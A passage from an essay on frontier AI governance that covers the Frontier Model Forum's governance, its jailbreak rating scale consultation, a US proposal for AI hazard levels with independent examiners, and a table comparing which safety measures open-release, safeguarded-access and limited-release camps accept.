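Hospitals that lose their records and the volunteers who maintain the software those hospitals use have no seat in the Frontier Model Forum. In 2023, the founders promised in *Our purpose* to create an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the board of members' representatives.

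Mistral raised the same problem in its reply to the index, objecting to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Its answer is to publish models that anyone can examine. But a company that publishes weights also decides for everyone else, and the hospital can do even less about that decision because nobody can reverse it.

Publishing the criteria would let outsiders challenge them. The Forum is accepting comments on its jailbreak scale until 21 December 2026 and plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. It will consider the comments in consultation with its members, so an outside group such as a hospital association can object but cannot force a change. Governments are not always more open. The White House, for example, has not published its review framework.

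An American proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would go further. Government agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, similar to the biosafety levels for laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear power plants. The hospital would still not choose which models companies release, but it could read the rules, and someone who did not work for the developer would check compliance. There is no evidence yet from AI that this would work. The comparison with banks also suggests that examiners may be hard to recruit, since they need to understand a model about as well as the people who built it, and those people are expensive to hire.

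### Measures that the three camps accept

Supporters of open release, general access with safeguards, and limited release agree on more than their letters suggest. They all accept measures that let each developer decide who gets its model. They disagree mostly about measures that would restrict that choice, or that a developer cannot apply after publishing the weights.

| Measure | Open release | General access with safeguards | Limited release first |
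|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about threats and incidents | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Helping defenders to find and repair flaws | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Targeted legal action against unlawful copying of closed models | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Making tests before release compulsory | No common position | OpenAI accepts | Anthropic accepts |
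| Giving selected defenders a head start | Some accept | Accept for the strongest security tools | Accept |
| Checking identities before unlocking dangerous abilities | Mostly reject for downloads | Accept | Accept |
| Monitoring users and closing accounts | Only hosting companies can do it | Accept | Accept |
| Keeping the weights of the most dangerous models private | Some accept | Accept in practice | Accept |
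| Banning open-weight models as a category | Reject | Reject | Reject |

The agreement on testing is limited because neither Anthropic nor the letter's signatories have said which test result should keep a model's weights private.
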